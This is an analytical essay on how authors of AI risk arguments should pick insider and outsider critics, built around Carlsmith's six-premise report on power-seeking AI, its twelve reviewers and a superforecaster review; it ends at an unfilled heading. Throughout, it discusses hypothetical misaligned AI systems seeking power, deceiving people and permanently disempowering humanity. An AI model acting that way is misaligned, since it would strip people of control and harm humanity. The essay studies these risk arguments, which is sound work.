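# Choosing critics for AI strategy arguments: insiders and outsiders

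## What there is to criticise in an AI strategy argument

An AI strategy argument is a chain of premises about how artificial intelligence will develop and what people should do about it, meant to guide decisions before anyone knows the outcome. Examples include a forecast of when machines will match human researchers, an estimate of the risk that AI ends in disaster, and a case for a licensing law over a voluntary code. Foundations use such arguments to choose what to fund, and governments use them to choose what to regulate. Because the events are years or decades away, the author can seldom wait for them and depends on other people to find the faults. Some of those critics are insiders, who belong to the author's community and know its literature and vocabulary. Others are outsiders, who come from another field or circle and may lack that background.

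*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a much-discussed example. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential; extinction is the clearest case. He worries that a capable system whose objectives differ from what its makers intended would have a reason to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. He limits this worry to APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and accurately represent what power over humans would let them do.

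He then states the worry as six premises, all dated "by 2070", and gives each a probability. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
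| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities are conditional, which is easy to overlook. The 65% beside premise 4 applies only to futures in which the first three premises hold, so it does not mean that a trillion-dollar disaster is more likely than not. The chance of all four together is about 14%, and multiplying all six probabilities gives roughly 5%. Carlsmith attached heavy warnings to this original estimate. High-end guesses for the premises raised the result to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his own figure had risen above 10%.

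The report makes no recommendations. Its author sets aside what anyone could do about the risk and how work on it compares with other causes, so a funder who wants to act on the 5% needs further premises.

### Why events seldom settle the matter in time

Carlsmith picked 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims confirmed or falsified. But 2070 was nearly fifty years away when he wrote, and decisions about AI strategy come before then. Waiting for proof is also useless in the case that matters most, where his conclusion is true, because only the catastrophe would prove it.

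Reaching 2070 without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which forecasts were better. If one forecaster had given a 5% chance of catastrophe by then and another 50%, they would have given 95% and 50% to no catastrophe, so that outcome would favour the first by 1.9 to 1. One coin flip landing heads is slightly stronger evidence that the coin is two-headed rather than fair, at 2 to 1.

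Evidence along the way can mislead too. Carlsmith's later essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of a boat passenger who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there is no waterfall, a sign at one mile will say so. Only one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of death starts at 8% and rises to 10% if the boat passes the one-mile mark without a sign, although the passenger will probably survive. If nobody upstream can hear whether a waterfall is big or small, the evidence about whether it is deadly arrives last. Carlsmith expects AI to give some earlier clues, but he doubts that anyone knows the order in which they will come.

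Experiments help with only part of the chain. In the discussion beneath *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter observes that a claim such as "superintelligence could cause extinction" cannot rest on solid technical detail, because nobody has such a system to test or a theory of one. Premise 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, ought to be easier to settle, but two people in the same discussion disagreed about it. One gave it a probability of about 90%. The other replied that firms were plainly trying already and offered a bet, with spending above $1 billion a year as a possible test. The first answered that the premise concerns the moment when APS systems become feasible, by which time some other design might have overtaken them. The report doesn't specify how strong the incentives must be, so the premise was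 still open to dispute several years later.

### The errors a critic can find

Much of what follows comes from Carlsmith himself, who was unusually free with the weak points of his own case.

The simplest error is a false premise. Carlsmith puts a 20% chance on there being no strong incentives to build APS systems, chiefly because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning or understanding power. A critic who showed that there would be no such incentives would undermine every premise below this one in the table. A critic who persuaded him to lower his estimate for strong incentives from 80% to 40% would halve the final figure, to about 2.6%.

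A weak inference is harder to spot because every statement in it may be true. Writers on AI risk often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should therefore beware of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans will also control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith's own six-premise argument does not formally rest on this analogy. It multiplies the probabilities of its premises, which is valid, so any weak inferences would be in his reasons for each percentage.

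Critics can also point out considerations that an argument omits. Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to disaster, but he says catastrophes of the same type could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one that did not even look attractive, or a system outside the APS definition might seek power. For this reason he calls his estimate a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, repeats this caution in its summary.

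An omission is an error only if the author's question required the missing material. The essay *Beyond Catastrophe* faults Carlsmith for neglecting "uber-beneficence", a future that a well-aligned AI guides towards flourishing. But he had written at the outset that there were many ways to be excited about AI and that he was examining one specific worry. Good futures would matter a great deal to somebody deciding how fast to build AI, but they don't change the probability that his six premises are true.

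Badly set probabilities can survive a line-by-line check. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes finding this problem in his own estimates fairly soon after releasing his report. He had put 65% on APS systems arriving by 2070 and 5% on catastrophe by the same date. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so if he saw such systems arrive, he would expect to feel 92% sure that humanity would avoid catastrophe. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that. No event had refuted his estimates in the meantime, and none of the report's six probabilities had looked absurd alone, but they seemed absurd to him when he combined them in a way the report had not.

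Critics can dispute whether Carlsmith's anticipated fear was good evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but they should not raise it in advance. Carlsmith considers this comparison and says it is a judgment call. He trusts his future self because that self will have seen more.

Calculation errors are the least interesting kind and the easiest to agree on. The product of the six premises' probabilities is correct, but the same later essay misstated a probability of 0.00002% that it quotes from the philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk. It first gave this as one in five hundred thousand, and a reader wrote in to say that it was one in fifty million. Both were wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, and the text now has the right figure, one in five million.

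Disputes over which calculation to do are less tidy. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, combined many possible settings of the premises and reported a headline risk of about 1.6%. This is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. A commenter on the forum version objected that this is the wrong average to use. If a person thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the geometric mean is about 7%, but the probability they should bet on is the ordinary average, 25.5%. Bates preferred to present the whole spread, and his claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% could be true even if the right probability to bet on was much higher.

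The last kind of error is in how the author divides up the question. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and ten to 35%, so an author who is reluctant to give very high probabilities can lower the probability of any conclusion by adding steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses it and adds that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat later ones as more independent than they are. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this proves little, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using fewer premises also has a drawback, because a single premise can hide several things that must all go wrong.

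The argument can also be divided in other ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers nearly the same ground, but it treats a system's having the wrong goals and its seeking power to achieve them as two separate claims, whereas Carlsmith's premise 3 is already about power-seeking. According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, framing the task as avoiding a catastrophe rather than reaching a safe state may lower estimates. A critic who tests premises one at a time will miss this kind of error.

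### Accepting the premises and having the context

The words "insider" and "outsider" combine two facts about a critic, which are whether the critic accepts the argument's premises and whether the critic has its context. A shared premise is a claim that the argument needs and that author and critic both already accept. Context is the definitions, earlier debates and unstated assumptions that a reader needs in order to understand the argument as its author means it. For example, Carlsmith's premise 3 compares two difficulties and concerns only how a system would behave on the inputs it would meet if deployed, but a reader without the context could easily take it to mean "alignment is hard".

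| | Has the context | Lacks the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the premises** | A colleague in the same research community | A newcomer who agrees, such as a student on an AI safety course |
| **Doubts the premises** | An informed sceptic, such as a philosopher who has read the literature | A stranger to the subject who takes it for science fiction |

The critics authors meet most often are colleagues in their own community. Carlsmith thanks 22 people for input on earlier stages of his project, and writes that the people he talks to most about these issues, his friends and colleagues, are "heavily selected" for being concerned. He expects this to colour his thinking in ways he cannot fully correct.

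Informed sceptics know the same literature but draw different conclusions from it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's premises, noting that he has dropped their conditional form and added labels, then argues that the formal theorems offered in support of power-seeking do not establish what the argument needs. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) agrees that a sufficiently intelligent process would become dangerous "in the limit", but doubts that this reasoning justifies believing in specific dangers in the near future.

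Newcomers who agree with an argument get less attention. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk* began as a course project and explains the steps and the multiplication in Carlsmith's report in plain language. The instructions on a workshop poster from Imperial College London are to assign each point a probability and "simply multiply". Carlsmith attaches warnings to that same step. Work like this spreads an argument without testing it, and an author who counted such readers as reviewers would be counting approval from people who may not yet know what the argument depends on.

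Carlsmith in 2013 is a good example of a stranger to the argument. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he recalls someone from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, bringing up AI risk at a picnic. He laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Eight years later he published the report. A critic can evidently come to make the argument himself, but we can't tell from Carlsmith's case alone whether reading tends to persuade people or whether those who aren't persuaded stop reading.

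Members of the community can still lack the context for a particular text. Yudkowsky is among the 22 people whom Carlsmith thanks. In the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, he derided the 5% estimate as a product of the multiple stage fallacy and said that it involved only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter, who also thought the report suffered from that fallacy, pointed out that premise 2 is about strong incentives, not whether anyone would try, and about APS systems, a much narrower class than agentic AI. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. He fears misaligned AI even more than Carlsmith does and rejects the estimate as far too low, so he does not fit neatly into either row.

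## One report and its reviewers: "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked people inside and outside the AI safety community to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Twelve reviewers have let him publish their comments and probabilities. Another 21 people with excellent forecasting records answered nearly the same questions in a second round that ended in 2023. Readers can compare how critics of different backgrounds treated the same six premises.

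The same foundation paid the author, invited the reviewers and collected their answers, so the reviewers all came from the people it thought to ask. The public set of reviews is also incomplete, because an academic economist who works on AI wrote one but declined to make it public in the same format.

### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy sent reviewers a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. They were to read the report and email brief answers to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who would pass them to Carlsmith by default. Reviewers could separately send any comments they didn't want Carlsmith to see. They could also ask Carlsmith questions by email or on a call while they read.

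The form asks for probabilities even where a claim is loosely defined, because Open Philanthropy preferred a rough number to a word like "plausible". A footnote explains what such a number means. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win a prize if a ten-sided die lands on one chosen face than if the event happens.

Before giving probabilities, reviewers had to say whether the report's aim made sense to them and to summarise its main argument. Ben Garfinkel, who studied AI governance at Oxford, summarised it in eight steps, using his own vocabulary partly so that any misunderstanding would show. Carlsmith replied that the summary matched what he meant, though a few points were more specific than he intended, such as Garfinkel's account of planning as running simulations.

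In the comments beneath *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he and Carlsmith had not yet understood each other about planning. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program simulates the consequences of possible moves before choosing one, but its trained network can also pick a move in a single pass, without that search. In Garfinkel's strict sense, only the version with the search plans. Carlsmith used a looser sense, in which a system plans if something like a simulation happens inside it and shapes its output, and he thought a single pass through a network could do this in principle. The difference matters because Carlsmith's case for power-seeking works best for systems that can foresee what power would let them do.

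Garfinkel sent his objections in the same document as his summary, so this wasn't a full comprehension check, in which a critic must restate the argument to the author's satisfaction before objecting. But the summary showed where he and Carlsmith differed, and it let Carlsmith confirm that Garfinkel had understood nearly everything else.

### The twelve public reviews

Carlsmith (2021) published the first reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021, with a table of the reviewers' numbers. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. The table labels the premises, in order, as timelines, incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe.

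| Reviewer | Position at the time | Overall probability | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk | over 77% | Advanced AI will come sooner, and society will handle it incompetently |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Researcher, Center on Long-Term Risk | 65% | Useful warnings may never come, and the response would be inadequate |
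| Eli Lifland | Forecaster with the group Samotsvety | 30% | The report should ask how humanity reaches safety, since many actors could cause disaster |
| Ben Levinstein | Philosopher, University of Illinois | 12% | Neglects the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Neel Nanda | AI safety researcher | 9% | Treats decisions to deploy as too rational |
| Christian Tarsney | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 3.5% | High-impact failures are less likely, and perhaps humans ought to hand over power |
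| David Wallace | Philosopher of physics, University of Pittsburgh | 2% | Advanced AI will come later, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous 1 | Software engineer on an AI research team | 2% | Warnings and feedback would prevent high-impact failures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Recent economics graduate | 0.5% | Competing systems would keep a misaligned one in check |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance researcher, Oxford | 0.4% | Doubts that most objectives lead a system to seek power |
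| Anonymous 2 | Academic computer scientist | under 0.001% | Neglects links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI |
| David Thorstad | Philosopher, Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 0.00002% | Too little positive argument for power-seeking, and disempowerment would not be permanent |

The reviewers' highest estimate is nearly four million times their lowest. The median is 2.75% and the mean is about 17%. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave estimates above it.

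Carlsmith's position in the middle of this group is weak evidence that he was right, because the middle depends on who was chosen to review. Three more reviewers who agreed with Soares would have raised the median to 9%, while three more who agreed with Thorstad would have lowered it only to 2%.

Thorstad's figure drew the most ridicule. One commenter on the reviews laughed at it and recommended calibration training, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, but agreed that some of these were "pretty ridiculous". Almost all of the gap between Thorstad's figure and the others comes from two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's. A useful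 reply would address his reasons for those two numbers rather than the size of the total.

### The sceptics doubted different premises

Background did not determine belief among the insiders in this table. Soares and Garfinkel both knew the literature on AI risk well, but their totals differ by a factor of almost 200. Garfinkel had also read earlier drafts and discussed them with Carlsmith. He wrote in his review that he would probably have changed his mind on more points if he had not already seen so many of them.

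Garfinkel mainly doubted instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that for most objectives a capable planner would do best by gaining power. He distrusted talk of an AI system's "objectives" and thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that do not seek power. He put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 15%. Thorstad, who was much less alarmed than Garfinkel, also wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence and later addressed the subject in a paper on power-seeking theorems. In 2023, a critic of the report similarly argued that a toad could better reach its goals if it controlled humanity's resources, but this does not mean toads are disposed to seize them.

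Garfinkel also asked whether AI systems would be single units or loose collections of parts, more like companies. A large engineering project such as the International Space Station is the work of thousands of people and many pieces of software. If AI does such work in a similarly divided way, he thought, comparisons with human evolution become much weaker and comparisons with institutions somewhat stronger. Carlsmith agreed that this could be important. Garfinkel shared most of Carlsmith's background, and his objection was to how Carlsmith had framed the question.

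Soares accepted the power-seeking argument but thought Carlsmith too optimistic about people. They disagreed, for example, about what would follow an AI accident that cost a trillion dollars but left humanity in control. Soares thought such accidents unlikely, because a system able to do that much damage would probably be able to take control. He also expected society to ignore the warning, and pointed out that COVID-19 had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had provoked a strong public reaction. The first anonymous reviewer, the software engineer, trusted warnings and feedback enough to put the chance of high-impact failures at only 10%.

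The outsiders did not agree with one another either. Wallace's estimate was 2% mainly because he gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070. His other answers imply a risk of about 17% if they do arrive by then, twice the 8% that Carlsmith's original numbers imply, so Wallace was more worried than Carlsmith about the systems themselves. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* lists a philosopher named David Wallace, presumably the same one, among the signatories of a 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce extinction risk from AI.

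In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Aschenbrenner, who described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate", compared a misaligned AI system to China and Amazon, which are powerful and have their own aims but face rivals who hold them in check. He thought the case for disaster needed either a sudden leap by one system or many systems deceiving people in the same way for years. Carlsmith replied that he was assuming neither, because misaligned systems could compete with each other while humans fell behind all of them.

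The sceptics' doubts overlapped little. On timelines, Wallace and Aschenbrenner gave the lowest probabilities, 10% and 25%, while Thorstad gave 75%, more than Carlsmith. On high-impact failures, the software engineer gave 10% and Wallace 95%. Taking the reviewers' median answer to each of the six premises and multiplying the medians gives about 14%, five times the median of their overall figures. Most reviewers found most premises fairly likely, but several found one or two very unlikely, and these often differed between reviewers. Carlsmith would have missed most of these objections if he had asked one sceptic and taken the answer as typical.

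Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers, who all worked in or near computer science, each put the incentives premise at 50%, against Carlsmith's 80%. Their background may explain the lower figure. The software engineer thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. But three people reviewing one report are too few to establish a tendency, and they may have written 50% because they were unsure.

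The catastrophe column also shows why a low number needs an explanation beside it. This premise covers only futures in which nearly all of humanity has already lost power for good, and Carlsmith gave it 95%. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because he thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. That is premise rejection, an objection to a claim that Carlsmith does make. The anonymous computer scientist gave it far below 0.1%. Carlsmith marked this answer as a possible misreading, and it looks like one, because it would make sense if the reviewer was estimating the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.

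### The objection to multiplying stages

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all argued that the way Carlsmith divided up the question had made his total too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares illustrates the multiple stage fallacy with numbers. If someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain gives every step of an argument a probability of about 50%, six steps give a total of about 1.6% and three steps give 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

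The arithmetic is right, but it does not fit Carlsmith's numbers especially well. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%, and that of the three in his shorter version is 36%. If he had put steps near 50% out of modesty, the shorter version should have given a much higher final probability than it did. Carlsmith thought this check proved little, though.

Soares also thought that later probabilities should become extreme. If the early premises come true, a story written in advance has been right so far, and whatever made it right probably makes the rest more likely too. Carlsmith accepted this in general. Very fast AI progress or widespread incompetence, for example, might make several premises true. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend much on when AI arrives or on how well society responds.

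The last part of the objection concerns which outcome requires several things to happen together. In Carlsmith's version, disaster requires six things to happen, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares reversed this, suggesting that survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone modestly uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes survival only 22.5% likely. Soares did not endorse those numbers, but used them to show that the same modesty can support either conclusion.

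Carlsmith replied that this calculation works only if survival requires all three conditions. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving whenever a condition was missing, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46%. He also argued that some claims really do have many parts. The chance that somebody wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is tiny, and it would be a mistake to raise the estimate just because the claim has several parts. He thought an argument should follow the divisions its subject actually has, and that three was close to the minimum here, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem and people have to fail to solve it.

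Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one system and ask whether it would take over, whereas lasting safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64%, so very high probabilities may be reasonable. Lifland suggested starting from the safe state and asking how humanity could reach it, as a board-game player thinks about winning positions. Carlsmith agreed that the number of actors mattered, but thought this framing would bring in many risks outside the report's scope.

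Some of the reviewers' own estimates are relevant to the dispute. Kokotajlo's answers for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he gave the multiple-stage problem as a reason for the gap. Soares got 77% from a three-premise version and 69% when he then guessed at all six premises. He thought both figures were too low.

Garfinkel is the more persuasive source for the objection because it weakens his own conclusion. His answers multiplied to 0.4%, but in the comments on the reviews he wrote that he would have expected something closer to a couple of percent, and that the number of steps might have biased the result downwards.

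So people on both sides get a higher number when they judge the outcome as a whole than when they multiply the probabilities of its parts. It isn't clear which number is wrong, because multiplying may exaggerate small doubts, but people are also prone to find a vivid story more likely than its parts allow. A critic can show an author that the two methods give different results, but deciding between them would take a record of similar forecasts with known results, and nobody has one for this subject.

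### The superforecasters

The company Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report. Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. The philanthropic Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the Future Fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract, which also paid for separate forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

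The forecasters worked alone at first. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added their judgments. The last round of updates was in May 2023. The published figures are the medians of everyone's final answers.

Their survey closely followed the one that the earlier reviewers had completed, but added one question. The new question described the worry about multiple stages, citing Soares, and asked whether the forecaster's multiplied probability differed from a direct estimate and in which direction. One group of critics clearly improved the survey given to the next, which probably would not have included this question without the insiders' objection.

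The table compares the superforecasters with Carlsmith and the twelve public reviewers. It uses Soares's quick answers to the six-premise version and leaves out the two answers that reviewers did not give.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Public reviewers, median | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 58% |
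| High-impact failures | 65% | 73% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability as given | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that advanced AI will arrive, that people will want to build it and that alignment will be hard. Multiplying their median probabilities for each step up to and including high-impact failures gives about 10%, compared with his 14%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after such failures. The superforecasters thought that humanity would almost certainly recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster, and most of them doubted that a permanent loss of power would count as an existential catastrophe. A reader who saw only the final estimates, their 1% and his 5%, could wrongly conclude that they thought advanced AI was far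 off.

Their medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall figure was 1%. This gap is consistent with Soares's objection, if people give a higher figure when they consider the whole outcome at once. But multiplying medians is a poor guide to what individuals think, and for the public reviewers the product was higher than the overall figure. Each forecaster's separate answers would be better evidence than either product.

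Carlsmith also had to interpret some of those answers. One forecaster gave separate numbers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. Good Judgment's data listed 0.01% for another forecaster on several questions where Carlsmith thought the written review implied something different, such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer at all. He discussed these changes with Good Judgment before making them in the public spreadsheet, and explained them in a note. The changes seem reasonable, though it is awkward for an author to edit his critics' data.

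The forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the 80% they gave for APS systems by the same date. The two terms are defined differently, so both numbers could be right, but Carlsmith doubted that the definitions justified so large a gap. The forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The written reviews had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to bare numbers, particularly on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a record. He also already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so another such group did not surprise him much. He was even less inclined to defer on catastrophe, which he regarded as substantially a question of ethics. He compared himself to the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion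 Tournament, a forecasting study, who had also kept their higher estimates after hearing from superforecasters.

He did accept that he had to lower his estimate a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised it, lower numbers had to reduce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an author's estimate is 10%. He thinks there is a 75% chance that the forecasters will come in below him, and he would go up to 16% if they did not. To be consistent, he must go down to 8% if they do, because three quarters of 8 plus one quarter of 16 is 10. The more confident he is that their estimates will be lower, the less he should reduce his own when they are.

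Carlsmith's point about track records is fair, but it applies to him as well. The superforecasters have at least been right about other things, and he has no comparable record on questions that resolve in 2070. His other reason, that their arguments had not persuaded him, is weaker than it looks. He comes close to saying so himself when he notes that most of the difficulty may lie in how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows about. Good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that weighing, which is the part of their judgment least likely to appear in a written review.

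## Who ends up available as a critic

Open Philanthropy could invite reviewers for Carlsmith's report only from people who already knew the subject or were willing to learn it. That pool was skewed from the start, because people who find an argument convincing are more likely to join the field that studies it. An author who consults the specialists will therefore hear plenty of agreement, and would hear much of it even if the argument were weak.

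### How a field fills with people who agree

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand competent people read an argument, and it persuades 10% of them. Of those 100, 30% become specialists in the subject. Of the other 900, 1% do, perhaps because they enjoy the puzzle or want to refute the argument. The field then has 39 members, and 30 of them, or 77%, accept an argument that persuaded only 10% of its competent readers.

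Now suppose the argument is much better and persuades 50% of its readers. If people join at the same rates, the field has 155 members, of whom 150, or 97%, accept the argument. This argument persuades five times as many readers as the first, but in both cases most specialists accept the argument.

The table shows how much one person's opinion reveals about which kind an argument is. The last column is the larger chance of hearing that opinion divided by the smaller.

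| Opinion heard | Chance if the argument persuades 10% of readers | Chance if it persuades 50% | What the opinion favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random reader accepts it | 10% | 50% | Better argument, 5 to 1 |
| A random reader rejects it | 90% | 50% | Worse argument, 1.8 to 1 |
| A specialist accepts it | 77% | 97% | Better argument, 1.26 to 1 |
| A specialist rejects it | 23% | 3% | Worse argument, 7 to 1 |

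Independent agreement from ten specialists would favour the better argument by about 10 to 1, which is stronger evidence than agreement from one random reader but weaker than agreement from two (25 to 1). A specialist's rejection is the most informative answer in the table. On this reasoning, Garfinkel's 0.4% estimate for Carlsmith's conclusion deserves particular attention because he worked in the field.

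The size of the field distinguishes the two arguments better than the specialists' level of agreement does, since the better argument attracts 155 people and the worse one 39. But to judge an argument by the size of its field, someone would have to know how many people read it and chose not to join, and nobody records that. Grants and fashion also affect how many people join. Departures further distort the level of agreement. If six of the nine dissenters in the smaller field tire of being outnumbered and move to other work, the share who accept the argument rises from 77% to 91% without anyone changing their mind.

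The example already allows for people joining a field because its central argument is good, since everyone the argument persuaded may have had excellent reasons. The specialists would still mostly agree even if the argument had persuaded few people. However, the example ignores what specialists learn after they join. If years of study tend to expose bad arguments, a specialist's agreement is stronger evidence than the example's ratio of 1.26 to 1. Testing this would mean asking specialists what they believed before they started, and a philosopher of religion has done this in her own field.

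### Philosophers of religion and belief in God

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes surveys of academic philosophers in 2009 and 2020 that both asked about theism and atheism. According to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, about 67% of respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards atheism. But *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) reports that 72% of the 47 philosophers of religion in the 2009 data were theists, compared with 12% of the other philosophers. In two later surveys, the corresponding figures were 73% and 24%, and 61% and 15%.

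The 2009 figures resemble the invented example quite closely. Among the 931 respondents, about 25% of the theists specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with under 2% of everyone else. These percentages don't show whether the belief or the specialism came first.

Theists and atheists have each read the pattern in their own favour. A 2009 post on the blog What's Wrong with the World argued that the philosophers who had studied the arguments about God in depth were the most likely to accept theism, so the rest of the profession was too confident in its atheism. According to *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (exapologist, 2012), the main reply was that religious people choose the subject and then judge its arguments by what they already believe.

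De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and blogs, asked them open questions, and analysed 139 replies. When asked why they had chosen the subject, 44% named their religious upbringing, their religious identity or both, and a third mentioned philosophical interest. She thinks upbringing and identity probably influenced more of them than said so, because philosophers like to see themselves as guided by argument.

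De Cruz's figures allow a rough reconstruction of what her respondents believed earlier. Of the 85 theists in her sample, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. If each of them changed only once, the sample started out with 86 theists and 32 non-believers, which is 73% theists, against 72% at the time of the survey. So the theist majority was there from the beginning, and their studies hardly changed it. A post on the blog Skeptic Ink also concludes from De Cruz's data that selection explains the pattern better than expertise does.

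Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, points out that the number of people who changed their minds means little without accounting for how many were theists to begin with. On the reconstruction above, 12 of the 86 original theists (14%) lost their belief, while 11 of the 32 original non-believers (34%) became theists. Measured this way, study seems to favour theism. De Cruz instead compares the groups as they stand now, and finds that a far larger share of the non-believers than of the theists had switched.

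Neither comparison shows how the arguments affect people, because the survey reached only those still in the field. Atheists whom the arguments convert have a reason to stay in philosophy of religion, while those who find them weak may move to another subject and never be surveyed. The 34% could therefore also be a result of selection.

Studying a subject may still have some effect on people's views of it. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes De Cruz on an earlier survey in which philosophers rated arguments about God. She first attributed the results mainly to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but a finer analysis convinced her that specialising also made a difference.

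De Cruz argues that a philosopher who learns about this self-selection need not give up her views, since having religious parents doesn't make anyone worse at philosophy. She also warns that specialists may mistake agreement among themselves for agreement in the wider profession. She may be right about each specialist, but counting specialists is still a nearly worthless way for an outsider to judge whether God exists.

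Philosophy of religion is an imperfect comparison for AI safety. Religious belief often begins in childhood, but hardly anyone grows up fearing misaligned AI, so people who join AI safety are more likely to have joined because an argument persuaded them. This makes AI safety closer to the invented example than philosophy of religion is. It also makes these people more likely to have judged the argument on its merits, though it doesn't make their agreement with one another much more informative.

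### Outsiders who volunteer and outsiders who are paid

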